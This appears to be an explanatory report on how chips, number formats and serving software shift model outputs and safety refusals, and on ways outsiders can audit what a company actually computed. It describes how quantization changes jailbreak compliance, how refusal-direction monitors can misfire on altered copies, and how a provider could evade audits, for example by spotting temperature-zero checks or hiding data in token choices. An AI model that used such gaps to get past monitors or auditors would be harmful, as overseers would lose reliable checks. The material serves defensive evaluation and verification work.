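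*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a model's most likely next token changed between two runs of the same prompt. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there. If one token had begun a refusal and the other a helpful reply, the change could have altered the outcome of a safety test.

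Such swaps are rare for any single token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compared a small model's top token at each step when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%, and in every case the two leading logits were less than 0.05 apart. Running the same texts alone a second time produced no changes.

Small rates add up over a long answer. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of a swap, the chance of at least one in 500 tokens would be

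$$1 - 0.9981^{500} \approx 61\%$$

and in an answer of several thousand tokens a swap would be almost certain. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, show what happens next. They ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most had almost nothing in common position by position. The new text can still mean the same thing, so a different answer isn't necessarily a worse one.

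### The study of 12 configurations

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these differences affect test scores. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five mathematics and programming tests, using greedy decoding. They ran each model in 12 configurations, varying the type of Nvidia GPU (A100 or L40S), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32).

The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. On AIME'24, a mathematics test, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations in bfloat16. The standard deviation fell to 5.74 points in the more precise binary16, and to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Its answers varied in length by about 9,000 tokens.

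The 9-point figure amounts to about three problems, since AIME'24 has only 30. On MATH500, which has 500, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point, although more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere. The two models that don't write long reasoning varied by less than two points even on AIME'24. A safety team should therefore worry most about small tests and reasoning models.

Averaging over repeated answers also makes scores more consistent. When Yuan and colleagues had the reasoning model pick tokens at random in proportion to their probability, and averaged 64 answers per problem, its accuracy on AIME'24 varied by only 0.37 points across six configurations.

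### The effect of serving software

Changing the program that runs a model can affect its test results more than changing the chip. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) kept the weights, the GPU and the 16-bit format fixed, and changed only the inference engine, the program that loads a model and serves its answers. One model scored 78.5% on a mathematics test in the reference engine and 61.9% in Ollama. Its vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal) differed by 8.9 points between engines. The causes included custom kernels, the reuse of earlier calculations, and different default settings for processing logits (the scores used to choose each next token). The default settings are easy to correct once someone notices them. The gap between engines was about as large on another type of Nvidia GPU.

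Batch size alone has a much smaller effect on refusals. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) compared three small models' answers to the same prompts at different batch sizes. An automatic grader flagged many changes in behaviour, but Kadadekar read 63 of them and found that only 17 were real. The rest were grading errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate of change was about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the automatically graded rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, with 159 changes towards refusal and 81 towards compliance.

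### Anthropic's three faults

In August and September 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of the faults, two of which affected only TPUs.

The earliest was a routing fault. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August, a routine change to how the system spread requests across servers sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to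 return to it.

On 25 August, a wrong setting on the TPU servers began to corrupt some output. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a reply to an English question might include a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The compiler fault came from mixing two levels of precision. Claude computes next-token probabilities in bfloat16, but the TPU's vector circuits work in 32 bits, and the XLA compiler converts some steps to 32 bits to save time. Probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005, for example, are equal in bfloat16 but not in 32 bits. Different steps could therefore rank different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token disappeared from the list of candidates. Anthropic had already found this problem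 in December 2024 and added a workaround.

In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch properly and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another fault. To save time, the TPU used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations this method returned completely wrong results. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on CPUs. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It switched to an exact method and to 32-bit arithmetic for some steps, which slowed the models slightly.

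Anthropic gives no share of requests for either TPU fault.

#### Why the evaluations missed them

Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tries the change on a small group of users. These checks didn't detect the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints looked random. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the rise with a routine load-balancing change.

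A rough calculation shows that an average score could have revealed little. If requests on the wrong servers lost 20 points of accuracy, the average would fall by 0.16 points with 0.8% of requests affected, and by only 3.2 points with 16% affected. A test of 1,000 questions has a sampling error of about 1.3 points if the model gets 80% right.

Anthropic has since built evaluations that separate working from broken versions more reliably, and it planned to run them continuously on its production systems. Anthropic's account is about quality and gives no figures for refusals, so it doesn't show whether the faults weakened any safeguard. But a fault that removes the most probable token could weaken one if that token was the start of a refusal.

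### Refusals at lower precision

A chip's supported number formats often determine which copy of a model it runs, and the evidence on how such copies behave is mixed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for one model in three formats on its developers' own safety tests:

| Format | Refused or redirected harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 88.9% | 81.5% |
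| FP8 (8 bits) | 89.7% | 81.6% |
| NVFP4 (4 bits) | 88.5% | 82.1% |

These differences are negligible, although the figures combine all types of harm and could hide shifts in opposite directions.

Other models changed more. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models on harmful medical requests. Converting Qwen2.5-7B to 4-bit integers lowered its refusal rate from 37.3% to 30.7%, even though its accuracy on medical questions held up better than any other model's.

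Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, studied the cause in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one test, Kaya altered a copy of the model to stop it refusing, took the first eight tokens of a compliant reply from that copy, and had the model continue from them. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Kaya also read a sample, which suggested a larger increase of about 19 points, but with a wide margin of error.

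Llama-3.2-3B changed in the opposite direction. In a test with 400 jailbreak prompts and no forced opening, its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%, compared with 45.0% for the original. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

#### Size or pattern of the error

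Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. If $W$ is the original grid of weights and $E$ is the rounding error from the conversion to 4 bits, the altered models had weights

$$W + aE$$

with $a$ set to −1, ½, 1 or 2. The effect grew almost in proportion to $a$, and reversing the error appeared to reverse the effect, though neither reversed result was significant on its own. Six versions with shuffled or random errors of the same size averaged close to no change. The specific pattern of rounding therefore mattered more than the number of bits.

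Mixed hardware is a problem here because each number format rounds differently. In MXFP4, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks fell by 16 points, while Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies about as often as the original model. A 4-bit format from the program llama.cpp changed neither model significantly. A company that uses MXFP4 on one maker's chips and NVFP4 on another's is running two differently altered models, and a safety test of one is weak evidence about the other.

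Kaya found no significant change in any rate at 8 bits after correcting for the number of tests. Verdicts still changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, in both directions, so one changed verdict is weak evidence of damage.

#### The stored context

Engineers can also compress the KV cache, where a model keeps intermediate values for the text it has already processed. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this with 320 harmful requests:

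| Model | Refusal rate at 16 bits | Refusal rate with a 4-bit cache | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 49.7% | 13.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.4% | 20.2% |

Of Mistral-7B's 114 refusals, 23 turned into compliance, but its refusal rate fell by only about two points because about 16 responses changed the other way. Some of these changes are probably the kind of noise that Kaya found at 8 bits. Noise is a much less likely explanation with a 2-bit cache, since every model in the comparison lost about half of its refusals or more.

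#### Monitors of internal activity

Researchers have found that refusal in many models depends largely on one direction in the model's internal values. A monitor can measure how far the values point in that direction. In the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya found that this reading fell by 0.80 when the reply had a forced compliant opening and by 1.42 when it didn't, although behaviour changed only in the first case. A monitor with a fixed threshold could therefore raise false alarms, or miss real ones, on a copy that behaves just like the original. The monitor's owner would have to reset the threshold for each copy. *Silent Alarm* (2026) offers a tool that shows how a model's internal recognition of danger changes between precision levels, and in which layers.

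### The missing test on several makers' chips

No published study seems to have run the same safeguard on several makers' chips and compared the results. Yuan and colleagues used only Nvidia GPUs, as did Pape and colleagues. Three other pieces of work come close.

Fu and colleagues ran four models on three Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910, repeating each prompt 50 times with different requests in the batch. The probabilities varied by about the same amount on all four chips. This is reassuring about Huawei's hardware, but the study compared each chip only with itself, and two equally steady chips can still give different answers. The prompts were ordinary exam questions and did not test refusals.

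*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), on the Ling 2.0 language models, compares training on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs and on another type of GPU. The average difference in training loss stayed within one-thousandth. Loss is averaged over so many tokens that it could easily miss a change in the few that decide whether a model refuses.

Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, moved a safety tool to another maker's chips. The tool, a large language model, graded 20 other models' answers to questions about values and safety. Yu ran it on 16 Ascend 910 chips, along with a separate model for medical images. Getting both to work took 12 changes to the source code of Huawei's version of the inference engine, and Yu had to turn off several features that would have made them faster.

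Some faults were obvious, such as crashes under heavy load, but another silently corrupted the image model's output when Yu split the model into two stages across the chips. After the repairs, the image model matched or beat its reference scores on two public benchmarks. For the safety grader, a team would also want to grade the same answers on a GPU for comparison, because a small shift in how it grades could change the safety scores of all 20 models.

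None of these studies includes an FPGA.

### Making the arithmetic identical

Engineers can avoid some of this testing by making different chips produce the same numbers. The simplest way is to calculate everything in 32 bits, but this doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores most weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each multiplication. It needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged between configurations. Answers can still occasionally diverge because the order of additions varies.

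Batch-invariant kernels instead add numbers in the same order however many requests share the chip. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published kernels of this kind and reported that they made matrix multiplication about 20% slower. In Kadadekar's study, the verdict changed on 22 of 55 suspect prompts with ordinary kernels and on none with batch-invariant ones. Gond and colleagues measured a 63% drop in speed compared with Nvidia's own library, from 527 trillion operations per second to 194 trillion, because the batch-invariant kernels leave out several of the techniques that make Nvidia's fast. In a test of a whole server, a single request that needed a repeatable answer slowed the whole batch of 11 requests from 931 tokens per second to 415.

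Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 to avoid slowing everyone down. The server writes tokens with its usual fast kernels, then checks them in groups:

1. For requests that need repeatable answers, it holds back each group of new tokens.
2. It recalculates the group in a batch of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order.
3. If the tokens match, it releases them to the user.
4. If one differs, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there.

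Checking takes little compute because a model can process many known tokens at once, and more than half of the requests never had to go back. The overhead depends on how many requests need repeatable answers.

LLM-42 and batch-invariant kernels work only within one type of GPU. ReproFuse, described in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), is designed to work across types. It loads 16-bit weights, converts them to 32 bits inside the processor and adds the products in an order that depends only on the size of the matrices. It uses ordinary fused multiply-adds, whose results IEEE 754 specifies exactly, instead of the GPU's matrix circuits, whose internal rounding differs between generations.

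An A100, an L40S and an H100 gave the same bits in all seven test cases. With LayerCast, the three chips did not all agree in any of the seven.

| Method | What stays the same | Speed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCast | Most answers, across Nvidia GPU types and batch sizes | Slower than 16-bit inference | Rare swaps |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Answers at any batch size | Matrix multiplication 20% to 63% slower | Other GPU types |
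| LLM-42 | Answers to chosen requests | Close to normal if few requests need it | Other GPU types |
| ReproFuse | The main matrix multiplications on three Nvidia GPU types | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast | Attention, normalisation, token selection and other makers' chips |

ReproFuse's speeds are relative to LayerCast, not to ordinary serving. An H100's general circuits do 32-bit arithmetic roughly a fifteenth as fast as its matrix circuits do 16-bit arithmetic. This matters less while a model generates text, because the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, but it should make processing long prompts considerably slower.

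ReproFuse could probably extend to AMD's GPUs, since its kernels are written in Triton, which also compiles for them. Extending it to TPUs would be harder, because a TPU's systolic array does the multiplication in its own fixed order. ReproFuse may therefore suit audits and safety tests better than everyday use. It also can't help when two chips use different number formats, and it would reproduce a programming mistake on every chip.

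### The argument against determinism

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that deterministic inference is the wrong goal. A language model defines a range of possible answers, and a test that looks at one fixed answer per prompt can miss dangerous ones. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a prompt once in 1,000 attempts. A single greedy answer will almost certainly look safe, and a tester would need about 3,000 random samples for a 95% chance of seeing the harmful reply. Users who send the prompt a million times will see it about 1,000 times. Joshi and colleagues add that under deterministic inference, an attack that works once will work every time.

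Their evidence is a good reason not to judge safety from single greedy answers. It is a weaker argument against identical arithmetic, because software that picks tokens at random can repeat its choices if it starts from the same number, called a seed. A tester can run 3,000 seeds on one chip to see the range of behaviour, then repeat the same runs on another chip.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three goals: identical bits, a stable distribution of answers, and stable meaning. A safety team mostly needs the distribution to be stable, so that a model refuses a given request about as often on every chip. Identical bits would guarantee this but aren't necessary.

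### What a portability standard would specify

A standard for portable safety tests would have to specify what developers disclose, how much results may differ between chips, and when to test again. The existing standards for number formats and operators cover arithmetic, so a model can pass all their tests without anyone checking whether it still refuses harmful requests.

#### Disclosure of the stack

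Pape and colleagues looked at 35,000 machine learning papers and found that authors rarely report which inference engine they used. A safety report should at least list:

- the type and number of chips, and how the software divides the model among them
- the number formats of the weights, the calculations and the KV cache, and the method of conversion
- the versions of the inference engine, compiler and kernel libraries, with any settings that affect precision
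- the batch size, the method of choosing tokens and the seeds
- the exact text sent to the model, including anything the software adds
- the stack that runs each classifier, monitor or automatic grader

The added text can greatly affect test results. Llama 3.2's standard template puts the current date into the prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that when a test ran past midnight, the change of date alone made up to 37.6% of prompts appear to give different answers on different GPUs.

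#### Tolerances

The most efficient comparison gives both systems the same prompts and looks at the difference in refusal rates. Suppose the verdict changes on a share $d$ of the prompts, equally often in each direction. To be reasonably confident (with a 90% interval) that the true difference is within a margin $m$, a tester needs about

$$n \approx d \left(\frac{1.645}{m}\right)^2$$

prompts. If verdicts change on 10% of prompts, a margin of two percentage points takes about 680. A margin of five points, which Kaya used, takes only about 110, but it would accept a model whose rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 5%. The margin should therefore be much tighter for the most dangerous requests, and the test correspondingly larger.

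An average can also hide the loss of individual refusals, as Mistral-7B's average did. For the most dangerous requests, a tester could sample many responses to each prompt on both systems and compare the refusal rates prompt by prompt. This would distinguish refusals that have weakened from those that were always inconsistent.

Developers could set tolerances for numerical differences by measuring how much results vary. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) pools results from every configuration it treats as acceptable, such as an A100 and an H200, and flags only results outside that range. But each new type of chip can widen the range. With one model, pooling the two GPUs made it hard to detect a small change in the randomness of token selection. A standard could avoid some of this problem by setting a separate range for each type of chip and limiting how far apart the ranges may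 be.

#### When to test again

| Change | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| New type of chip, number format or converted copy of the model | All safety tests, and new thresholds for classifiers and monitors |
| New FPGA configuration | The same, because the circuit itself has changed |
| New compiler, kernels, inference engine or token-selection code | A paired refusal test and a comparison of monitor readings |
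| New batch sizes or routing rules | Small tests that run continuously on every platform in service |

The continuous tests should report results for each platform separately. If a fault affects only TPUs, and TPUs serve a tenth of the traffic, the combined score changes by only a tenth as much as the TPU score. A user who keeps resending a refused request may also eventually reach the weakest platform, so the worst platform's result matters more than the average.

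Developers will want a quicker check for routine updates. It needs to include requests that the model ought to refuse, and harmless ones that resemble them. Checking only that the new version assigns nearly the same probabilities to ordinary texts can miss changes in how it responds to jailbreak prompts. In Kaya's experiment with half the rounding error, Llama-3.2-3B's probabilities on harmless replies had hardly changed, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points.

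## Checking from outside what a mixed fleet computed

A company that tests its own safeguards knows which chips and software it used, but an outside auditor usually has to take the company's word for it. The auditor may want to confirm that a declared model produced certain answers, or that a declared training run produced certain weights. The auditor could repeat some of the work to check, but the numbers will differ slightly on different chips even if the company was honest.

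The auditor therefore needs a rule for how much difference to accept. If the rule is too strict, honest work will fail the check, and if it is too loose, a company can pass while running a cheaper model or a lower-precision copy of the one it declared. Companies have a reason to substitute a lower-precision copy because it costs less to run.

### Comparing the words a model picks

DiFR, the method from Karvonen and colleagues, checks text that a language model has written. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so two honest runs can differ completely. DiFR avoids this by having the company and the auditor use the same seed, and therefore the same random numbers:

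1. The company generates an answer with the agreed seed.
2. The auditor feeds the prompt and the answer into a trusted copy of the model, which calculates the logits for every position in one pass.
3. At each position, the auditor adds the shared random numbers to the logits. The token with the highest total is the one the trusted copy would have picked.
4. The company's token gets a score equal to the gap between its own total and the highest one. If the two tokens match, the score is zero.
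5. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a limit based on trusted runs.

For a company's token $t$, the score is

$$\delta = \max_i (\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t)$$

where $\ell$ stands for the logits, $g$ for the random numbers and $T$ for the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. Suppose the company's chip gives two tokens totals of 5.30 and 5.29, and the auditor's chip gives them 5.29 and 5.30. The two sides pick different tokens, but the score is only 0.01. Lower precision causes bigger gaps. With a 4-bit copy of one model, about 1% of tokens scored 1.35 or more.

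Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on Nvidia's A100 and H200 GPUs. For the model that was hardest to check, a 300-token sample from a 4-bit copy had a worse average than an honest sample more than 99.9% of the time. Detecting a KV cache compressed to 8 bits took several thousand tokens. The company does no extra work, and the auditor's single pass takes much less compute than generating the text.

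A more sensitive version compares the model's internal values. The company multiplies them by an agreed random matrix and sends the auditor the few numbers that result. Two tokens are enough to detect a 4-bit copy of the model. However, a company could generate the text some other way and run the declared model over it afterwards to get valid numbers, so this doesn't prove that the declared model generated the text.

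The auditor needs the model's weights, so customers can use DiFR only on open-weight models. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Two of them, Groq and Cerebras, design their own chips, so this is the closest thing to a test across chipmakers. Groq's answers were closer to the 16-bit reference than those of a GPU with an 8-bit KV cache. Cerebras's diverged more, but it also used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the gap. The test set the temperature to zero so no seed was needed. A dishonest service could notice temperature-zero requests and run the full model only for them.

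### What a wider tolerance lets in

Average scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, show what an auditor gives up by accepting more kinds of chip. The trusted copy ran on an H200 in every case. The scores are real, and the three limits are invented for the example:

| What the company ran | Average score | Limit 0.005 | Limit 0.03 | Limit 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared model, H200 | 0.00 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
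| Declared model, A100 | 0.02 | False alarm | Passes | Passes |
| Declared model, H200 with different inference software | 0.06 | False alarm | False alarm | Passes |
| 8-bit copy, H200 | 0.01 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| 8-bit KV cache, H200 | 0.02 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| 4-bit copy, H200 | 0.05 | Caught | Caught | Missed |

Raising the limit enough to accept the honest A100 run would also accept both 8-bit substitutes. Raising it enough to accept the other software would let in the 4-bit copy as well. Longer samples wouldn't solve this, because the difference between the honest A100 run and the H200 is consistent and wouldn't average out. A chip from another maker could easily differ by more.

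Better statistics help somewhat. By capping the largest individual scores, Karvonen and colleagues could still detect the 8-bit KV cache when they treated both GPUs as honest. They left the other software out of the honest group because they considered its differences too large to count as noise.

The way the software divides the work among chips evidently also contributes to these differences, since the average score fell to 0.00 when four A100s shared the model. With separate limits for each type of chip, a company could run the 8-bit copy on an H200 and claim to have used an A100. The auditor would therefore also need attestation to establish which chip the company used.

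### Narrowing a dispute to one operator

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, set a separate error limit for each operator in the model instead of one limit for the finished text. A check has up to five stages:

1. The model's owner publishes hashes of the weights and the graph of operators, along with the error limits.
2. The company runs a job and publishes a hash that commits it to the input and output.
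3. A challenger repeats the job on other hardware and opens a dispute if the results differ by more than the limits allow.
4. The company splits the graph into parts and commits to the values that pass between them. The challenger picks the earliest part whose output is outside the limits, and they split that part again until one operator remains.
5. If the operator's result is outside a theoretical error limit, the company loses. Otherwise, a small committee repeats the operator and votes, using a tighter limit based on measurements.

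If each round halves the graph, 5,000 operators take only 13 rounds, since $2^{13} = 8{,}192$. By then both sides have agreed on the inputs to the one operator left, so they don't have to argue about errors from earlier in the model.

The theoretical limit starts from the worst error that IEEE 754 allows, which for a sum grows in proportion to the number of terms, $n$. Rounding errors partly cancel, so Yao and colleagues also use a limit that grows with $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 16 times tighter for 4,096 terms. The measured limits are tighter still. Yao and colleagues set them by running 50 inputs per model on an RTX 4090, an RTX 6000, an A100 and an H100, then tripling the largest difference between any two GPUs.

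Yao and colleagues then tried to cheat by altering a model's intermediate values just enough to change its answer. Against the measured limits, all 1,250 attempts on each of three models failed. Against the tighter of the theoretical limits, up to 2.4% of attempts succeeded on Qwen3-8B, a language model. None of 1,000 honest runs caused a false alarm, but that result is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.3%, which would cause 3,000 disputes per million honest jobs. They expect cruder cheating, such as using a different model or changing the number format without declaring it, to fall far outside even the theoretical limits.

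The reported overhead is only 0.3%, and settling a dispute takes the challenger roughly as much computation as running the model once. But all the tests used 32-bit arithmetic, which is much slower than the 16-bit arithmetic most companies use. Rounding in bfloat16 is 65,536 times as coarse, so the limits would have to be far wider and the success rate against attacks might fall. Yao and colleagues say that TAO could in principle cover TPUs after new measurements. Because the measured limit comes from the largest difference between any two chips, the least accurate chip in a mixed fleet would set the limit for all.

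An auditor can deter cheating without checking every job. If cheating saves the company $1 per job and the auditor checks 5% of jobs, a fine of more than $20 for each violation caught makes cheating unprofitable, as long as the checks rarely miss one.

### Replaying on the same kind of chip

In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe their company's service, which checks answers with no tolerance for differences. Each request specifies the model, GPU type, driver, software and seed. The company that runs the model publishes an encrypted record of the request and answer. If somebody challenges it, a committee repeats the job inside trusted execution environments and checks whether every byte matches.

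In theory, EigenAI would catch any substitution that changed a single bit of a checked result. Alves and colleagues report that their matrix kernels reach 95–98% of the speed of Nvidia's library. In 10,000 runs on two H100 servers, all the results matched. Between an A100 and an H100, none did, although the logits differed by only about one ten-millionth. The comparison covers the logits as well as the text, so a difference too small to change a word still counts as a failure. So a mixed fleet would need a separate group of checkers for every type of chip. A hardware fault can also look like fraud. During testing, faulty memory caused mismatches until the engineers turned on error correction.

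Exact checking may not need the same chip or special kernels. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a program that runs on an ordinary CPU and predicts every bit of a GPU's result. The program copies the way each GPU's matrix circuits add numbers. An A100, for instance, adds eight products at a time and cuts off any bits outside a 26-bit window. The program also uses a 4-gigabyte table of the GPU's results for one type of exponential. Its predictions matched the results of four types of Nvidia GPU. Most of the tests covered individual parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, but one covered a complete pass through the model.

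Two popular inference engines gave repeatable results without any changes, except in a few kernels for integer formats that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. To repeat a calculation exactly, the auditor needs the same details of chips, number formats and software that a safety report should list. The batch size is the only one of these details that changes constantly, and recording it takes one number per step. The content of the other requests in the batch did not affect the results.

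Cankaya argues that the rounding errors then work as a fingerprint of the company's hardware and software. However, batches of four and five requests sometimes gave identical results, and with prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size no longer affected the results while the model read the prompt. A company could therefore sometimes add an undeclared request without changing the answers to the others.

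### Proof-of-learning and training transcripts

Checking a training run means checking a long chain of steps that ends in one set of weights. In proof-of-learning, a method introduced in 2021, the developer regularly saves the weights and records the data used between saves. A verifier chooses some of these intervals, repeats the training in each from one saved copy and checks that it arrives at the next. Ansari describes Yonadav Shavit's version for regulators, in which the chips' firmware records hashes of the weights. Inspectors compare hashes from a sample of chips with the training transcript, the developer's record of the run.

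Both schemes depend on replay. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) warn that small differences in arithmetic can build up over a repeated run and lead to different weights. Shorter intervals between saved copies leave less time for this but require more storage. For Marin's model, 1,000 copies would take up about 8,600 terabytes.

Researchers disagree about how closely a replay has to match. *SEDULity* (2025) has verifiers compare hashes of the weights after each stage they repeat, so a stage fails if even one bit is wrong. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients and accepts differences within a measured range, because exact replay is hard with training software designed for speed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses hashes to check the data and a tolerance to check the arithmetic.

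The newest system largely avoids the problem by repeating steps on the developer's own chips. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), software records a fingerprint of the weights before and after each training step, along with hashes of the data and of the optimizer's state (the running averages that guide each update). It links the records so that nobody can remove one unnoticed, then repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. If the developer misreports 300 steps, the chance of repeating at least one of them is about 95%. The software computes each fingerprint by multiplying each grid of weights by a fixed, narrower grid, which makes it very hard to change just a few weights without changing the fingerprint. The linked records also make it harder to join pieces of different runs and present them as a single run, an attack that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025)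 warns about.

Liu and Sharma tested models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters on Nvidia GPUs. With the system running, training the largest took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The system detected data that the developer had added, removed or swapped, in any amount likely to affect the model. It should suit a mixed fleet, because each chip's work could be repeated on the same chip. But the checking program runs on the developer's machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that obfuscating its code prevents the developer from tampering with it. A rival state wouldn't accept that assumption. The system also can't detect a training run on which nobody installed it.

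Zero-knowledge proofs show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. They would remove the need to replay the calculation or trust the developer's machines, but they are far too slow for large models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it is long, it is often random, and its state changes at every step. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each update for a model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving one update of Marin's model would take up to 15 hours.

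In April 2026 Ansari classified training transcripts as an idea without a working prototype. Liu and Sharma released a prototype in September, but it is for checking scientific claims, where the developer usually wants to pass the check. Nobody has tested a system like theirs on a frontier training run or against a hostile government.

### How hardware standards could help

Published error limits would help the tolerant methods most. IEEE 754 leaves chipmakers free to approximate functions such as exponentials, and Cankaya found Nvidia's results up to two steps away from the correctly rounded value. TAO uses the maximum errors that Nvidia publishes for such functions. If every chipmaker had to publish a limit for each operator and number format, an auditor could set a tolerance for each chip instead of one wide enough for the least accurate chip. The kappa measure in the P3109 draft is a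 start, but for long sums it can be too loose to help.

Makers would help exact checks most by disclosing how their circuits and kernels add numbers. Cankaya had to rely on other researchers' experiments to find out how Nvidia's matrix circuits work. Makers would give away little by describing such circuits themselves, since outsiders can already measure them.

Each operator would have a reference kernel, a slow, publicly available version that gives the same bits on every chip, as ReproFuse does for matrix multiplication on three Nvidia GPUs. Companies wouldn't use these kernels for everyday work, but auditors could use them to settle disputes over a single operator. The auditor would still need a tolerance for how far the results of the company's faster kernel may differ from the reference.

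A neutral cluster would let inspectors replay work without taking secrets away. Repeating 1% of Marin's run would take about 790 days on one H100 at 40% utilisation. The cluster would need at least 108 H100s to hold the training state, and these could finish in a little over a week. To replay a mixed run, it would need some of each maker's chips or an emulator for them. Emulation would let inspectors use CPUs they trust instead of a rival's accelerators, but it would be slow.

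Keeping the information secret would be harder than arranging the computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares that information to the location of nuclear weapons. Both sides would have to believe that only the verdict could leave the cluster.

### Tolerance or exact reproduction?

Checking that results match within a tolerance is more practical today than requiring identical bits. It works across chips that will never give the same bits, the maker doesn't have to disclose its kernels, and an occasional memory error doesn't look like fraud. DiFR is already good enough for a customer who wants to know whether a cloud company has substituted a 4-bit model. A domestic regulator can use large fines to make up for some missed cheating.

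A determined company can use whatever freedom the auditor's tolerance allows. In Karvonen and colleagues' honest runs, up to about 2% of tokens differed between the two sides. If a company could choose between two tokens at 2% of positions, a billion tokens of ordinary-looking text could carry about 2.5 megabytes of hidden data. Rival states would worry about this far more than a cloud customer would. Exact reproduction removes that freedom from the results it checks, and Cankaya's work suggests that it need not slow the company down.

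Exact reproduction therefore looks like the better basis for audits between parties that distrust each other, if makers disclose how their chips and kernels add numbers. So far, almost all the evidence for it comes from Nvidia's GPUs and from inference. Until other makers' chips have emulators, an auditor could screen the whole fleet by checking that results match within a tolerance, and demand exact matches on a random sample of results from the chips that support exact reproduction. Companies that expected audits might then prefer those chips, which would give other makers a commercial reason to publish the same details.
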